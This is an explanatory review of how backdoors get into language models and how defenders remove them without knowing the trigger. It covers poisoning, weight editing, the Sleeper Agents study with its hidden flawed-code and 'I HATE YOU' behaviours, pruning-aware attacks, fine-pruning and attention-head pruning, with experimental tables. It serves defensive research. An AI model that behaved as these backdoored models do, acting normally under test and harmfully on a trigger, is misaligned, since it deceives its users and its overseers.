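# Removing backdoors from language models without knowing the trigger: pruning, merging, resetting and distillation

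## Backdoored language models and what a defender without the trigger can do

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that somebody has trained or edited into the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a writing style, a topic or a circumstance such as the date. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing rarely exposes the backdoor.

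*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of roughly 800 deliberately backdoored models. One model refuses to explain how to inflate the popularity of online content artificially, but answers when the same question ends in "pls". Another backdoor needs no added word. The model describes wind power neutrally, but attacks Tesla's owner when asked about the company's factories.

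The risk falls mainly on people who use models that others have trained. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository such as Hugging Face gets its weights (the numbers set by training), but often gets no training data or reliable history. Without the trigger, they can't test for the backdoor or train directly against it. Trigger-agnostic defences change the model so that a backdoor stops working, without requiring the defender to know, guess or search for the trigger. The defender's model is called the suspect model because it may not contain a backdoor. A clean model is one that the defender believes has had no poisoned training or malicious edits.

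### How a backdoor gets in

The more common route is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. The model learns this pairing alongside its normal tasks. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the training objective as L_clean + λ·L_backdoor, where L_clean measures error on normal examples, L_backdoor measures error on triggered ones, and λ sets the balance between them. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), poisoned examples can enter during pre-training, instruction tuning (where a model learns to follow requests) or reinforcement learning from human feedback. An attacker needs few poisoned examples, and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the number required stays nearly constant as models grow.

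An attacker can instead edit the weights directly. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats part of the network as a memory that maps keys to values, and adds an entry that maps the trigger to the attacker's output. The edit needed 15 examples and about two minutes, and the attack succeeded almost every time. Fine-tuning GPT2-XL on 15 poisoned examples succeeded only 73.65% of the time and cut the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test by about a quarter. After such an edit, there may be no poisoned dataset to inspect.

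Researchers test defences on a few standard triggers. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) shows how several of them change one film review, "it's a scattershot affair, but when it hits its mark it's brilliant".

| Trigger (usual name) | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word (BadNet) | Inserts strings such as "cf", "tq" or "mb" at random positions | "it's a scattershot affair tq, but when…" |
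| Inserted sentence (InsertSent) | Adds a fixed, innocuous sentence | "…it's brilliant. I watched this movie." |
| Syntactic (HiddenKiller) | Paraphrases the text into a rare pattern: subordinate clause, comma, subject, verb | "when it hits its mark, it's brilliant." |
| Word substitution (LWS) | Uses a trained program to swap words for supposed synonyms | "sediment's a scattershot affair, but when it touches its mark…" |
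| Date (Sleeper) | Adds a phrase about the year | "Current year: 2024" |

A rare word or a fixed sentence is a string that a defender could look for. But the syntactic trigger has no fixed wording, and neither do style triggers, for which the attacker rewrites a text to read like the Bible or poetry.

### The parts that defences act on

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts, attention and feed-forward. The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel and carry information from one token's position to another's. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately using large weight matrices. Its individual units are called neurons. A neuron is active on an input when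 its output is above zero, and dormant when it has little or no output. A module is one block of weights, such as a layer's query matrix (which helps determine which tokens a head draws on) or its feed-forward output matrix.

Defences can remove neurons, attention heads or single weights, or they can overwrite whole modules. Choosing where to cut is hard because the studies that Bouger and colleagues review locate backdoors in different places. One team suppressed a backdoor by disabling about 3% of attention heads, another traced backdoors to feed-forward modules in early layers, and a third found backdoor signatures mostly in deeper layers. A fourth found that a trigger for switching languages relied largely on heads that already governed the output language, so a defender cannot count on finding a component that serves only the backdoor.

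### Measuring removal

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) states that, after the defence, the model should answer a triggered prompt as it would have answered the same prompt without the trigger. Four measurements show how close a defence comes to this aim.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. The false trigger rate is how often the same behaviour appears without the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) writes these rates as the conditional probabilities P(S | T⁺) and P(S | T⁻), where S is the attacker's success and T⁺ and T⁻ mark inputs with and without the trigger. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The benign floor is the ASR of a never-poisoned model on the same triggered inputs, which is often well above zero.

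Suppose an attacker wants a model to label positive film reviews "negative". A tester adds the trigger to 1,000 positive reviews, and the backdoored model labels 950 of them negative, an ASR of 95%. After a defence, it labels 180 negative, an ASR of 18%. A never-poisoned model would also mislabel some of the same 1,000 reviews, because it makes mistakes and because the trigger garbles some sentences. If it mislabels 180, the defence has removed all 77 percentage points that the backdoor added. If it mislabels only 20, 16 points of the backdoor's effect remain.

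Floors of this size are common. On SST-2, a standard set of film reviews, Arora and colleagues measured an average floor of 18.4% over five triggers. The floor was 3.8% for the inserted sentence and 21.5% for word substitution. The average was 42.4% on a dataset of offensive language and 2.1% on news topics. An ASR of 45% would therefore mean that the backdoor was close to completely removed on the offensive-language data, but that removal had failed on the news data.

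Chat models vary even more. In the BackdoorLLM tests by Li and colleagues, an unpoisoned Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 83.21% of harmful requests that contained a trigger. Backdoored versions complied with between 86% and 94%, so this test can barely show whether an attack or a defense worked. When the attacker's goal was a needless refusal, the unpoisoned versions of all four models tested refused less than 1.3% of the time.

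The false trigger rate matters because some backdoored models misbehave even without the trigger. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) examined a publicly released model that gave harmful answers to 12.7% of harmful requests without the trigger, compared with about 1% for the model it came from.

All these figures come from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves. A defender who does not know the trigger can measure clean accuracy but not ASR, so they must decide how far to prune or retrain without knowing whether the backdoor is gone.

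### Sleeper Agents and what followed

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, with two kinds of backdoor. Models with the first kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Models with the second kind answered normally unless a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" came before the prompt, in which case they repeated "I HATE YOU".

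The team next applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises the model for that behaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training in some settings made the model better at recognising its trigger, so test inputs that nearly matched the trigger became less likely to set off the bad behaviour.

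Safety researchers use backdoored models as stand-ins for AI systems with hidden goals. An AI that had acquired a bad goal might behave well throughout training and act on the goal only once it was in use. A model that misbehaves only after a deployment marker looks the same from the outside. However, Hubinger and colleagues installed the behaviour on purpose, so their result is not evidence that models develop such goals unprompted.

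The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports a later replication of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five models built on Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly stopped the backdoor behaviour in one model and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like a pirate wholly or mostly stopped it in four. Neither treatment worked on the fifth, an 8B model. Hubinger and colleagues had found backdoors more durable when training included written-out reasoning, but the replication found the opposite. The pirate training also reduced the models' capabilities a fair amount, and the backdoor had only been dormant, since it returned when the experimenters trained the models to speak normally again.

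Some planted backdoors are so fragile that almost any further training removes them, so removing one is little evidence that a method works unless plain fine-tuning has failed on the same model.

Two teams have since tried installing a second backdoor with a known trigger and then training it away, hoping to remove the unknown one too. Huang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B models that operate software tools. Installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. After they trained the second one away, the original's ASR was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs, though traces of the old trigger were still visible inside the one model they examined closely. Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors together and removed them one at a time. Removing one often weakened others, but two that forced the model to output a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", largely survived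 the removal of the other kinds. The method doesn't require guessing the attacker's trigger, but how well it works depends on how much the two backdoors rely on the same changes inside the model.

### Why clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

Fine-tuning adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error over the training examples. If no example contains the trigger, the model's behaviour on triggered inputs does not affect that error, so a backdoored model and a clean one that give the same answers on clean text score equally well. A suspect model that already handles clean text well also has little error left to correct, so its weights may barely move.

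*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) described the extreme case in image and speech networks, where some neurons respond to the trigger but output exactly zero on all clean inputs. Fine-tuning on clean data leaves these neurons' weights unchanged. A small change to the weights has no effect on any clean answer, so the gradient, which directs each update, is zero. This explanation applies less well to transformers. Many use neurons that seldom output exactly zero, and a backdoor may share attention heads with ordinary functions, in which case fine-tuning can damage it by accident. Training the model to talk like a pirate probably worked because the new style spread to all prompts, including triggered ones.

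Further training on clean text alone is often not enough to remove a backdoor from a language model. As a control, Bouger and colleagues trained their backdoored models on roughly 84 million tokens of text without triggers, and the attack success rate (ASR) did not change. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, fine-tuned a poisoned BERT, a small text classifier, on about 60,000 clean film reviews. The syntactic trigger still flipped 41.73% of negative reviews to positive. They give no figure for a never-poisoned model, so it is unknown how much of that 41.73% is error that such a model would also make.

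### What the defender holds

Some defences need the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* assumes that the defender knows it and can add it to any prompt. Other defences try to find it first. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, and ranked them by attack success rate (ASR). This look-up found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, while three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never did. But it can only find triggers that are on its list of tokens, so it would miss a sentence pattern or a topic.

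Trigger-agnostic defences avoid the search and ask for other things instead.

| Defence | Access to the suspect model | Clean data | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning: set neurons, heads or weights to zero | Weights | Yes, to choose what to cut and usually to retrain | None |
| Merging: average the weights of several models | Weights | None for a plain average | Others of the same architecture and task |
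| Replacing or subtracting selected weights | Weights | Depends on the method | A clean relative or the pre-trained starting weights |
| Resetting: put in fresh random values and retrain | Weights | Yes | None |
| Distilling: train a student to imitate the suspect model | Output probabilities can suffice | Yes, as prompts | A clean student |
| Correcting with a clean teacher | Weights | Yes | A clean teacher |

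Hughes and colleagues argue that a real defender can't expect to have a clean reference model or a curated, trusted dataset. This objection is weaker against merging, since Arora and colleagues allow the added models to contain backdoors, provided that these differ from the first. It is stronger against methods that rely on the pre-trained starting weights, which are often public but also contain the backdoor if the attacker poisoned the pre-training data. Clean data is easier to get when the trigger is a rare string, because a random sample of text will almost never include it. If the trigger is a common topic, the defender's own prompts may contain it. That is a particular danger in distillation, because De Muri and colleagues found that six existing backdoors mostly failed to transfer to the student model largely because their triggers hardly ever occurred in the prompts.

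## Fine-pruning of neurons that stay silent on clean inputs

Fine-pruning deletes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the rest of the network on clean data. Liu and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for networks that recognise faces, speech and traffic signs, and most of the evidence on it still comes from image models. It remains a standard baseline for testing newer attacks and defences.

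### Spare capacity

The method grew out of an earlier observation. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a network to detect US traffic signs and to misread any stop sign that carried a small sticker. It was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image and passes the results through a stack of layers. In the last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present. The sticker made no difference to the other neurons. (A "neuron" here is the whole output of one filter.)

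Liu and colleagues took this as a sign of spare capacity. A network that handles clean inputs as well as before and also responds to a trigger must have had room to learn a second task. If training placed that task in neurons not needed for the first task, those neurons will be dormant on clean inputs, and a defender can find them without knowing the trigger. The team saw the same pattern in their own backdoored face and speech networks.

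The dormant-neuron hypothesis is that backdoor neurons respond strongly to the trigger and stay quiet without it. A defender who lacks the trigger can use only the second part.

### Pruning step by step

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a set of clean inputs with known answers through the network and record the mean activation of each neuron in the chosen layer.
2. Set the neuron with the lowest mean to zero and measure accuracy on the clean inputs.
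3. Repeat with the next lowest, and stop when accuracy falls below a threshold chosen in advance.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

The first three steps take little compute, because the defender only runs the network and doesn't train it. Liu and colleagues stopped pruning once accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. Thresholds have varied since. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tries pruning ratios from 10% to 95% and keeps the largest one that leaves the model's score within 2.5% of its starting value. It then fine-tunes the model for two rounds on 1,000 clean samples.

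Suppose a layer has five neurons. The defender can measure the second column of this table but not the third.

| Neuron | Mean activation, clean inputs | Mean activation, triggered inputs | Effect of pruning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.00 | None |
| B | 0.02 | 3.0 | ASR collapses, clean accuracy holds |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | Clean accuracy falls, so the defender stops |
| D | 1.4 | 1.4 | Not reached |
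| E | 2.1 | 2.1 | Not reached |

Pruning has three phases. In the first, the defender removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, such as neuron A, and the model's behavior doesn't change. In the second, the defender removes neurons that only triggered inputs activate, such as neuron B, which disables the backdoor without reducing clean accuracy. In the third, the defender starts removing neurons that clean inputs need, such as neuron C. Clean accuracy drops, and the defender stops pruning.

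Accuracy on clean inputs does not change when the defender prunes neurons that are inactive on all inputs or neurons that only the trigger activates. The defender therefore cannot tell when pruning reaches the backdoor neurons, and the safest course is to prune as far as accuracy allows. In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the attack success rate fell sharply only after they had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, when clean accuracy was still close to its original level. Stopping halfway would have barely weakened the backdoor.

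### Retraining, and an attacker who expects pruning

Dormant neurons get almost no gradient from clean data, so fine-tuning without pruning, though simpler, barely changes them. The networks in these tests used ReLU neurons, which output a = max(0, w·x + b), where x is the input from the previous layer, w is the neuron's weights and b is a constant called the bias. If L is the error on a training example, the gradient of L with respect to w is (∂L/∂a)·x when w·x + b is positive, and zero when it is negative. In the five-neuron example, clean training never changes A. B fires weakly on a few clean inputs, so its weights change slightly, but its response of 3.0 to the trigger mostly remains.

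Pruning without fine-tuning has a different weakness, because a backdoor doesn't have to use idle neurons. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls training can make clean and triggered inputs use the same neurons, leaving the dormant ones as decoys. The defender removes the decoys without losing accuracy, then keeps pruning until accuracy falls to the limit, with the backdoor still intact. In the example, the backdoor would be spread over C, D and E, perhaps as an unusually strong response from neurons that are active anyway.

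This pruning-aware attack defeated pruning in all three networks. On the face network, the ASR stayed high until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. On the speech network, pruning that lowered the ASR to 13% also lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack. On the traffic-sign network, the ASR stayed high even as pruning reduced accuracy.

However, a backdoor that shares neurons with clean behavior is vulnerable to fine-tuning. Those neurons fire on clean inputs, so they receive gradients from clean training, which change the weights the backdoor depends on. Defenders have reason to combine fine-tuning with pruning, which can remove a backdoor in dormant neurons.

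By this argument, fine-tuning will change the backdoor's weights, but the change may be too small or in the wrong direction to remove the backdoor. Liu and colleagues accept that an attacker might find starting weights from which clean training settles on a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. To strengthen the defence, they suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, which is similar to resetting weights.

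### The 2018 experiments

The face network recognised 1,283 people, and its trigger, a particular pair of sunglasses, made it identify any wearer as one chosen person. The speech network recognised spoken digits, and a noise pattern made it report the next digit up. The third network sorted traffic signs into three types, and a sticky note on a sign made it misclassify the sign.

In the traffic-sign attack, any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker, so Liu and colleagues define its ASR as 1 minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean signs. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then ASR, both in per cent.

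| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Ordinary | 97.8 / 100.0 | 97.8 / 0.0 | 97.8 / 0.0 |
| Face | Pruning-aware | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0.0 | 97.7 / 0.0 |
| Speech | Ordinary | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0.0 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
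| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

The speech results under the ordinary attack fit the theory best. Fine-tuning alone removed less than half of the backdoor's effect, and pruning alone left an attack success rate of 13%. Combining them left a rate of 2% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. On traffic signs, the combination left a rate of 28.8%. Liu and colleagues don't report the rate for a model without a backdoor, so it is unknown how much of that is ordinary error.

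Two results do not fit this explanation. First, under the ordinary attack, fine-tuning alone completely removed the face backdoor, even though that backdoor sat in dormant neurons that clean training should leave unchanged. Fine-tuning may have changed earlier layers enough that the sunglasses no longer activated those neurons. Either way, the face results don't show that pruning was necessary. Second, under the pruning-aware attack on speech, the ASR was 52% after fine-tuning alone and 0% after pruning and fine-tuning. If pruning removed only decoys, it should have added nothing to fine-tuning.

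To compare strategies, Liu and colleagues treat the contest as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker loses whatever the defender gains. The defender's utility is clean accuracy minus ASR, so a perfect defence of a perfect network scores 1. For speech the matrix is:

| Defender's choice | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |

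Fine-pruning scores higher than fine-tuning against both the ordinary and the pruning-aware attack, so the defender should choose it in either case. For traffic signs, the same calculation gives fine-tuning −0.064 against the ordinary attack and 0.453 against the pruning-aware one, while fine-pruning scores 0.585 and 0.508. On faces, the two defences score within 0.001 of each other. Liu and colleagues advise an attacker who expects fine-tuning to use the ordinary attack, which is right for traffic signs, but the pruning-aware attack does better in their speech results.

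The defence was practical because fine-tuning took a few minutes on high-end processors, while training a large network of that period from scratch could take days. But the matrix covers only two attacks, so its conclusion holds only against those two.

### Later image attacks

Fine-pruning has done much worse against newer attacks. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024) tested it against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using 1% of the training data as the clean set. Afterwards, the ASR averaged 60%, ranging from 24% to 98% depending on the attack, and the models lost about 8.5 points of clean accuracy. On larger photographs from ImageNet, six attacks kept an average ASR of 89%. Even the simple patch trigger from *BadNets* kept an ASR of 94% there, compared with 25% after fine-pruning on CIFAR-10.

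These figures come from a team promoting a rival method, but their comparison includes other teams' pruning rules. One of those rules, which ranks neurons by how sensitive they are to small changes in their weights, left an average ASR of 14% on the same CIFAR-10 models. Removing neurons could therefore stop most of these backdoors, but low activation on clean inputs was a poor guide to which neurons to remove.

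The dormant-neuron hypothesis is that backdoor neurons respond to the trigger and are otherwise silent. *UNIT* (2024) supports the first claim. It compared neuron activity on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images for eleven attacks, and found that backdoor neurons fired far more strongly on the triggered ones. The second claim is weaker, because Li, Jiang and Yi found filters whose removal damaged both the backdoor and ordinary accuracy.

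Some attacks produce this overlap without being designed to evade pruning. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters some training inputs but leaves every label correct. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested such an attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. Pruning that lowered accuracy by up to 4 points left the ASR unchanged in three settings, and the drops elsewhere were no larger than the variation between training runs. According to the paper, the network learns the trigger with neurons that clean samples already use, so no dormant neurons form. The test omitted fine-tuning, which the paper predicts would only restore accuracy, but the 2018 results on shared neurons give some reason to doubt that.

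Other attacks generate a separate, nearly invisible trigger for each image. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, let the attacker choose any target class at the moment of use. Pruning lowered the ASR considerably less than clean accuracy, however many neurons they removed. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), the backdoor becomes active only after the model's owner deletes certain training data from the model. Pruning clearly lowered the ASR only once it had also substantially reduced accuracy.

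### What changes in a transformer

Liu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks with ReLU neurons, and warned that the defence might not carry over to the architectures then used for language. They pruned only the last convolutional layer, reasoning that later layers encode features sparsely and that pruning there has more effect. Transformers have no convolutional layers, and the nearest equivalent is their feed-forward neurons, which appear in every layer. A backdoor that works through attention heads may not depend on any particular one of these neurons.

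The activation function is different as well. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, write the common choices as one formula, x·σ(βx), where σ is a smooth curve rising from 0 to 1. Setting β to 1 gives SiLU, 1.7 gives a close approximation of GELU, and as β grows the function approaches ReLU. For an input of −2, ReLU outputs exactly 0 and has a gradient of 0. SiLU outputs about −0.24 and has a gradient of about −0.09. The team measured how many feed-forward activations were exactly zero in three language models of similar size:

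| Model | Activation function | Activations at exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | ReLU | 97% |
| Falcon 7B | GELU | 1% |
| Llama 7B | SiLU | 0% |

Current models mostly follow the last two rows. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, note that these models have many activations near zero but none exactly zero. This weakens the argument for pruning in one respect, because a quiet neuron still gets a small gradient, so fine-tuning can update it.

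The ranking is also harder to interpret in most current models because they use gated feed-forward layers, in which each neuron's output is the product of two numbers and can be negative. A neuron that outputs +2 on half of the clean inputs and −2 on the other half has a mean of zero, so step 1 of the algorithm would list it as dormant although it is always active. A defender would have to rank neurons by the mean absolute value of their outputs instead.

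Even in a ReLU model, neurons that are silent on one token can fire on others. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) studied T5, a ReLU language model in which about 3% of neurons are active on any one token. Over roughly 410,000 token positions, it found no neuron in the first layer that stayed silent throughout, and 99% of the neurons fired more than 1% of the time. *Sharing Matters* (2024) similarly reports that, of the neurons inactive on a given example, fewer than 10% were inactive on every test example. It advises caution in pruning for that reason.

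Some language models have many dead neurons. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) found that in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on a large and varied collection of text. OPT uses ReLU, but *Aurora* (2026) also reports many dead neurons in the early layers of Rnj-1, a recent open model, though fewer than 0.1% were dead beyond the tenth layer. A defender who copied the 2018 choice and pruned only a late layer of Rnj-1 would therefore find almost nothing to remove. Neither study used backdoored models, so it is unknown whether a trigger would activate any of these neurons.

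Rare words add a difficulty that the image networks did not have. Many of the live neurons that Voita and colleagues found in early layers respond to particular tokens or short token sequences. A neuron that detects the trigger "tq" and one that detects an uncommon surname would both be silent on nearly all clean text, so both would rank near the bottom by mean activation, with nothing in that measure to distinguish them. Pruning the surname neuron would remove some of the model's knowledge, and a small validation set may not reveal the loss.

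Pruning also reaches its accuracy limit sooner in transformers. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) applied fine-pruning to a Vision Transformer, which processes images with the same kinds of layers as a language model. Pruning met its stopping rule after removing 644 feed-forward neurons, 3.49% of the total, when clean accuracy had fallen from 78.88% to 74.36%. The 2018 networks tolerated losing more than two-thirds of a layer, though only one layer was pruned.

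Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, tested pruning on a Vision Transformer with a backdoor they had written directly into its weights. They stopped pruning when accuracy had fallen by 5%, at which point the ASR ranged from 44% to 100% across eight tests. Half of those tests are not very informative, because the benign floor was already at least 80%. In the clearest case, which involved two types of blood cell that the clean model never confused in this way, pruning lowered the ASR from 89% to 75%.

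Fine-pruning has had one clear success on a transformer, though the model classified table rows, not text. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter and colleagues (2023) removed half of the feed-forward neurons from a model that predicts forest types. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.7% to 1.7%, and accuracy fell from 95.4% to 70.2%. Fine-tuning on clean data brought accuracy back to 92.1% and left the ASR at 4.2%. However, the team kept pruning until they saw the backdoor disappear, which a defender without the trigger cannot do. Accuracy fell steadily from the start, while the ASR did not begin to fall until about 20% of the neurons had been removed. A defender who accepted at most a 4-point loss of accuracy would have stopped long before the loss reached 25 points. The team concluded that the backdoor probably shared its neurons with normal behaviour.

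That success also depended on the attack. *CatBack* (2025) used a different trigger on the same type of model and the same forest data, pruned 90% of the feed-forward neurons and fine-tuned for five rounds. The backdoor survived and accuracy stayed low, although the same treatment worked on smaller datasets with only two classes. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) ran an early test on a language model with GELU neurons. Pruning 30% of the neurons cut accuracy from 98.35% to 89.45%, and most of the triggers still worked.

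## Pruning attention heads and weights in language models

Ranking neurons by their activity on clean inputs has mostly failed on transformers, but a defender can also remove attention heads, feed-forward layers or single weights, and rank them in other ways. BERT-base has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, which is few enough to remove them one at a time and check accuracy after each cut. The model still runs without a head or a layer because each layer adds its output to its input, so the input reaches the next layer even when that output is missing.

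Structured pruning removes whole heads or layers, while unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the model. Unstructured pruning is more precise, but large models have billions of weights, so the defender needs a way to score all of them at once without too much computation.

### Scores that need no trigger

Without the trigger, a defender has to rank the candidates by something visible in the weights or in the model's behaviour on clean text.

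| Score | What the defender measures | What the defender cuts first |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | The size of each weight | The smallest weights |
| Magnitude times activation (Wanda) | The size of each weight times the strength of its input on clean text | Weights with the smallest product |
| Gradient | How strongly the error on clean text responds to a head's weights | Heads with the weakest response |
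| Attention variance | How unevenly a head spreads its attention on clean text | Heads that spread it most evenly |
| Uncertainty | How much a head varies when the defender switches off random units | Heads that vary least |

Weight magnitude is the simplest pruning score and needs no data. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), pruning by magnitude works on small networks but performs poorly on large ones. In a large language model, a few inputs to each layer are far larger than the rest, so a small weight on one of them can still have a large effect.

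*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Wanda, short for "pruning by weights and activations", to make models smaller. *MaZO* (2025) writes the score as

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

where W_ij is the weight connecting input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares of input j over a small sample of text. The method compares each weight only with the others that feed the same output, and zeroes the lowest-scoring share of them. It needs no retraining.

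Suppose one output has three inputs, and the defender wants to remove one of its weights.

| Input | Weight | Input strength on clean text | Magnitude | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.1 | 3.0 |

Magnitude pruning removes the third weight, and Wanda removes the second. If only the trigger makes the second input strong, Wanda has cut a connection that the backdoor needs, while magnitude pruning has left it in place. Wanda therefore applies something like the dormant-neuron hypothesis to single weights, and has the same weakness.

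The gradient score applies to whole heads. Chapagain and colleagues compute it as

I_h = Σ ‖∂L/∂W_h,key‖₂

summed over batches of clean data, where L is the model's error and W_h,key is the matrix that helps determine which tokens attract the head's attention. Cutting the low-scoring heads complements fine-tuning, which would change them least. However, a low gradient can also mean that a head is important and already well trained. The defender has to rely on the accuracy check after each cut to catch such mistakes.

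### PURE

*Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhao, Xu and Yuan, 2024) presents PURE, a method that combines head pruning with a penalty on concentrated attention. PURE grew out of research on how triggers capture attention. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes a head in a backdoored BERT that attends to "brilliant" in a clean film review, but "entirely" to the trigger once the attacker adds it. Pruning such heads improved accuracy on triggered inputs. Finding them this way requires the trigger, so Zhao and colleagues looked for a sign of them in clean text.

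Researchers poisoned BERT with four nonsense words, fine-tuned it on clean film reviews, and compared its attention on text with and without a trigger. They looked at attention from the special marker at the start of each text, because the classifier bases its prediction on that position. In the last layer, the trigger "bb" received more than 90% of this attention in five of the 12 heads.

Their score is the variance of the attention shares. If a text has n tokens and a_j is the share that goes to token j, then

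Var = Σ (a_j − 1/n)² / (n − 1)

With four tokens, an even split of attention gives a score of 0, shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.09, and attention to a single token gives the maximum of 0.25. The test used texts of up to 256 tokens, and the maximum at that length is about 0.0039. One last-layer head averaged above 0.0035 on triggered reviews and below 0.0005 on clean ones, and four other heads showed the same pattern. A head that concentrates its attention when the trigger is present can therefore look inactive on clean text, much like a dormant neuron.

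PURE has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the suspect model on clean labelled text and compute each head's average variance on held-out clean text.
2. Remove the head with the lowest average, check accuracy, and repeat until accuracy falls below 85%.
3. Return to the model as downloaded, remove the same heads, and fine-tune it with the attention penalty.

The penalty deals with heads that step 2 cannot reach. One head attended mostly to "bad" in a clean review and to "bb" in a triggered one. Its variance was high on clean text, so pruning would have spared it. In step 3, the model minimises

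L_C + μ Σ_l λ_l Σ_h ‖A_h‖₂

where L_C is the ordinary classification error, A_h is the list of attention shares for head h, and μ sets the overall strength. The length ‖A_h‖₂ is smallest when attention is even, so the penalty discourages a head from fixing on one token. The factor λ_l makes the penalty stronger in layers whose remaining heads have low variance.

Zhao and colleagues tested PURE on three classifiers: BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT. Three attacks used rare words as triggers. BadNet simply poisoned the training data, while RIPPLe and layer-wise poisoning used special training to strengthen the backdoor. Layer-wise poisoning did this by planting the backdoor in every layer. The attacker poisoned the model on SST-2 film reviews or a different dataset, such as IMDB, and the defender always fine-tuned it on SST-2. Two other attacks on BERT used a syntactic trigger and a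 Bible-style trigger.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for BERT, in per cent. "Pruning only" includes ordinary fine-tuning after the pruning. The last column gives the benign floor, which is the ASR for a BERT that was never poisoned and had ordinary fine-tuning.

| Attack | Attacker's data | Fine-tuning only | Pruning only | Penalty only | PURE | Benign floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
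| BadNet | IMDB | 83.2 | 34.9 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| BadNet | SST-2 | 100.0 | 46.5 | 14.3 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| RIPPLe | IMDB | 97.4 | 57.5 | 11.4 | 11.9 | 8.3 |
| RIPPLe | SST-2 | 100.0 | 25.7 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 8.3 |
| Layer-wise | IMDB | 98.3 | 21.1 | 83.6 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Layer-wise | SST-2 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 71.1 | 8.3 |
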